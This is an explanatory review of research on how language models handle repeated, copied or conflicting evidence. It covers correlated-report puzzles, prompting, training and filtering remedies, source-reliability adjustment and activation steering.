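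In these puzzles, a source has a view of the fact, and each of its reports may misstate that view. If the source's view is always right, three of its reports are as informative as three from separate sources. If the reports never misstate the source's view, the second and third are copies of the first. Between these extremes, additional reports make the source's view clearer but can't correct a mistake in it. The table shows how the probability that three agreeing reports are right changes as the correlation between their errors increases, assuming both values were equally likely beforehand.

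| Correlation between errors | Worth in independent reports | Probability that the reports are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 65% |

One report adds ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, to the log-odds. Three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 add 1.7 times as much, about 1.05, which gives the probability of 74%. A reader who counted only one report would arrive at 65%.

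Shao and colleagues told each model how the reports arose, including the accuracy and correlation, and asked for a probability. They then repeated the puzzles with an instruction to use only each source's earliest report. They measured error as the squared difference between the model's probability and the correct one. The table shows how much the instruction reduced the average error, and negative numbers mean that the error increased.

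| Model | Reduction in error: independent reports | Reduction in error: copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.044 | 0.000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.044 | 0.000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.030 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.014 | 0.003 |

Opus and Sol gave almost exactly the correct probabilities without the instruction. When given it, they followed it perfectly and became less accurate whenever the extra reports contained information. An average squared error of 0.044 means the probabilities were typically off by about 21 percentage points. Haiku had given agreeing reports too much weight, so the instruction helped it when the reports were copies or near-copies and harmed it otherwise. Luna had mostly repeated the starting probability given in the prompt. With the instruction, it rarely gave the required answer, but it moved closer to the correct one when the reports were independent. Its gain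 with copies was too small to distinguish from chance.

The same instruction also affected two open models differently when they read the same evidence. Qwen 2.5 32B improved at every level of correlation, including by 0.078 with copies. Gemma 3 27B got worse by 0.026 with independent reports but improved by 0.043 with copies.

Part of the harm came from choosing each source's earliest report, which the rule keeps even if the source's next two reports disagree with it. If the rule had instead counted the majority of each source's reports as one report, its expected error with independent reports would have fallen from 0.045 to 0.019.

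A gentler note said that copies add nothing, that new reports from the same source can add something, and that the model should avoid counting them too much or too little. It did almost no harm to any of the four models in the table, but it reduced Haiku's error with copies by only 0.003. The puzzles also gave the exact correlation and related figures, which real search results lack. With those figures, Opus and Sol both matched the full-information answer on all 998 puzzles. When the researchers replaced the figures with a verbal description of the dependence, Opus matched it on 319 and Sol on 435.

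### Reasoning before answering

Step-by-step reasoning had hardly any average effect on answers in GroupQA, the collection of disputed questions and web pages. Naphade asked models for an initial answer, then told them to reason about the evidence. The average probability of "Yes" changed by less than half a percentage point. Increases and decreases can cancel out in this average, but the probabilities before and after reasoning were highly correlated across questions.

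The models included DeepSeek-R1-8B, which was trained to reason before answering, and Qwen3-32B, which can also do so. The finding may not apply to their normal use because the test asked for reasoning after the first answer, which a model might then defend. The experiment doesn't show how the same model's answers would differ with reasoning turned on or off from the start.

Other results suggest that reasoning helps with some parts of the problem. Shao and colleagues ran Opus and Sol with low reasoning effort, Haiku with its separate thinking stage turned off, and Luna with no reasoning effort. The two models that reasoned gave nearly perfect probabilities, but they may also be more capable.

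Comparing Haiku's results with and without written reasoning is more informative. Its thinking stage was off, but it could still write out calculations before its final answer. When the researchers told it not to show its reasoning, its average response fell from 189 tokens to 15, and the number of puzzles on which it reached the correct probability fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. Writing out the calculations probably helped, although the two runs took place at different times, so changes to the service could have contributed to the difference.

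Solving a stated probability problem is easier than noticing that a plausible passage is false. Under Lai and Huang's baseline prompt, the reasoning model o4-mini adopted fewer false answers than the other four models, but its adoption rose the most under Verify. The researchers retested it on 31 cases in which it had abandoned a correct answer, asking it to state what it knew, compare that with the passage and then answer. It adopted the false answer again in 27, and its explanations didn't mention the earlier answer or the conflict. Reasoning models can therefore still fail to use what they know. No known experiment has tested a reasoning model on copied passages with reasoning on and off.

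### Training a model to ignore repetition

Since prompts had only partly reduced the effect of repetition, the researchers in *Whose Facts Win?* trained it out of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. They kept one copy unchanged as a teacher and trained another as a student. The student's goal was to give the same answer probabilities when one of two conflicting tables appeared twice as the teacher gave when each appeared once. The training minimised this loss:

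L = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The part with a weight of 0.2 preserves the model's existing preferences between sources. The part with a weight of 0.8 penalises any change that repetition causes. Suppose the teacher gives a newspaper's answer a probability of 70%, but the student gives it only 30% after seeing the rival table twice. The divergence is

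0.7 × ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.7) = 0.34,

so this difference adds 0.8 × 0.34, or about 0.27, to the loss. Training reduces the loss by moving the student's answer back towards 70%.

The training data consisted of 1,500 conflicts about 12 invented entities, with newspapers and private individuals as sources. The researchers tested the student model on 361 other entities, with government and social media sources it hadn't seen in training. In the comparison between a government table and a repeated table without a source, the shift caused by repetition fell from 45.9 percentage points to 9.55, a reduction of 79.2%. With a social media source, it fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. These figures are for training combined with a prompt to consider credibility, so they don't measure the effect of training alone.

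In the comparison with no source, the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table. The experiment couldn't measure how many true claims the student would wrongly reject, because the entities were invented and neither table was true. The student also responded less to matching tables from two different users, which would be a mistake if the users had gathered the information independently.

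The researchers also tested the method on only one small model, using tables repeated word for word and single-letter answers. They acknowledge that simply deleting duplicates would work in this setting, and they don't know whether the training would carry over to ordinary documents.

### Removing copies before the model reads them

A filter can remove repeated evidence without changing the model. Metales and colleagues tested one in a system that learns from news. A judge model read reports of a claim and decided whether a smaller model should learn it. The filter grouped articles that appeared to be copies of one another and passed only the earliest report in each group to the judge.

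For their most realistic test, they inserted true or false claims into 15,084 real news articles. Some false claims appeared in groups of copied or reworded articles. Others came from two coordinated sources that agreed on a false claim but wrote separate articles. The table gives the percentage of claims that each judge accepted.

| Claims | phi4: all reports | phi4: one per chain | Llama 3.2: all reports | Llama 3.2: one per chain |
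|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 51 | 49 | 34 | 24 |
| False, copied | 57 | 9 | 56 | 7 |
| False, reworded | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
| False, reworded with invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |
| False, from coordinated sources | 62 | 61 | 30 | 30 |

The filter greatly reduced how often the models accepted copied and reworded false claims. It also lowered their acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2, which had relied on repetition to accept true claims too. Unlike the result for reworded articles, the result for word-for-word copies is partly circular, because the researchers had found those copies with the same software they were testing.

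The filter checked for rewording by comparing names, numbers and quotations. If fewer than 40% of those in a later article were new, it treated the article as a copy. This works well when a language model rewrites a story and keeps its details, but human journalists often add new ones. The filter recognised only 17% of 63 pairs of real articles that shared a source but used different wording.

Coordinated sources defeat the filter completely because there is no copied text to find. Requiring two chains before accepting a claim doesn't help either, since two coordinated sources meet that requirement. A counting rule is also vulnerable to small errors in detecting copies. If the filter recognises each of ten copies 92% of the time, the probability that it misses at least one is

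1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57,

and the missed copy then looks like a second source. In an earlier simulation with these detection rates, a rule requiring two chains accepted 57% of copied false claims but only half of true ones, because many true claims had a single source.

In that simulation, showing one report per chain reduced acceptance of copied false claims from 75% to 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 63% to 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Acceptance of true claims fell by about one percentage point for each model. Flash improved least because it usually accepted a claim after a single report.

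Naphade also recommends removing duplicates, and suggests deliberately retrieving documents that disagree and randomising their order. The GroupQA experiments give some reason to retrieve opposing documents, because models changed their answers less often when they began with evidence on both sides. But the experiments didn't test any of these steps as remedies, and seeking disagreement could give false claims too much prominence when nearly all reliable sources agree.

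### Why a fixed rule falls short

Sun and colleagues found that making a model rely more on a passage can help when the task is to report the passage, but hurt when stored knowledge should determine the answer. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) argue more generally against choosing one source in advance.

Suppose a system scores 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Let π be the share of documents that give the right answer. If a model's stored answers are right 60% of the time regardless of π, always trusting them gives an average score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Always trusting the document gives π − (1 − π) = 2π − 1, which is −0.5 when a quarter of documents are right and 0.5 when three quarters are.

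Someone who knows π, how often documents are right, can rely on memory when π is below 60% and on documents when it is above. On a graph of score against π, each fixed rule is a straight line, and this person's score follows whichever line is higher. Pham and Tran prove that the best achievable score always forms such an upper boundary. A rule that considers the evidence on each question also produces a straight line if it doesn't adjust for π. It may match the best method at one value of π, but it scores lower wherever another way of using the evidence would be better.

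The size of a disagreement between a model and a document doesn't indicate which one is wrong. A method called AdaCAD gives the document more influence as the disagreement grows. Pham and Tran tested it with Llama 3.1 8B, using wrong documents and questions the model had answered correctly unaided. With AdaCAD, the model answered 69.7% of the questions wrongly, compared with 19.9% with a simple prompt, which more often led it to abstain.

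Their own system asks a model for relevant facts from memory six times and gives more credence to facts that recur. It then estimates the probability that each possible answer is correct and adjusts the document's answer for the expected reliability of documents:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(π / (1 − π)) − ln(π₀ / (1 − π₀)).

Here π₀ is the share of correct documents in the system's training data, 25%. If the system gives a document's answer a probability of 40%, but users expect 75% of documents to be correct, the adjustment raises the probability to about 86%. The system answers only if its best candidate has a probability above 50%.

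On GRACE, a test with correct, incomplete, wrong and conflicting facts from a database, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B and 35.0 with Llama 3.1 8B, where the score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. The best existing methods scored 29.4 and 27.5. When the researchers mixed right and wrong documents in different proportions, the system's advantage was largest when most were wrong and disappeared when nearly all were right. It was never significantly worse than the best alternative, so on this test, resisting false documents didn't clearly make it worse at using correct ones.

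The system did less well on material unlike its training data. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained an altered fact, the system with Llama scored −29.1, beating a simple prompt by 11.1 points. A method that ignored the document and abstained on 62% of questions scored higher, at −9.5. On housing-law questions that the model mostly couldn't answer unaided, the system with Qwen scored 2.0, below the simple prompt's 11.4.

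Pham and Tran's mathematical argument is stronger than the evidence for their system. On GRACE they could set π to the true share of correct documents, but the operator of a search system would have to estimate that share. A single estimate may also mislead if the documents are reliable on some subjects and unreliable on others.

### Adjusting the balance inside a model

Another October 2026 study, *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, changes a model's calculations directly instead of adding a prompt or retraining it. Lou, Hu and colleagues recorded the internal activity of four open models when the models answered a question without a passage and when they read a contradicting passage first. Activity at each layer of a model is a long list of numbers. The researchers subtracted the average list with the passage from the average without it to get a direction pointing towards stored knowledge.

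Adding a multiple of this direction at one layer made stored answers more common, and subtracting it made answers from the passage more common. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained only the stored answer on NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose passages have substituted names.

| Model | Without steering | Steered towards stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 | 56.8 |
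| Qwen3 8B | 46.5 | 54.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8 | 80.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2 | 59.0 |

The direction also worked on other kinds of conflict. A direction that the researchers derived from NQ-Swap raised Llama's share of stored answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on another dataset, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on a third.

Steering could make correct answers wrong even when there was no conflict. On four sets of questions that a model had answered correctly without a contradicting passage, steering towards stored knowledge reduced accuracy from 100% to between 80.8% and 98.0%, and steering towards the passage reduced it to between 85.5% and 91.7%. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, so people who use a commercial model only through its provider's interface can't apply it.

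A constant amount of steering is a fixed rule, because it pushes every answer the same way whether the document is true or false. An operator could adjust the amount according to how reliable they expect the documents to be, in line with Pham and Tran's argument, but Lou and colleagues didn't test this.
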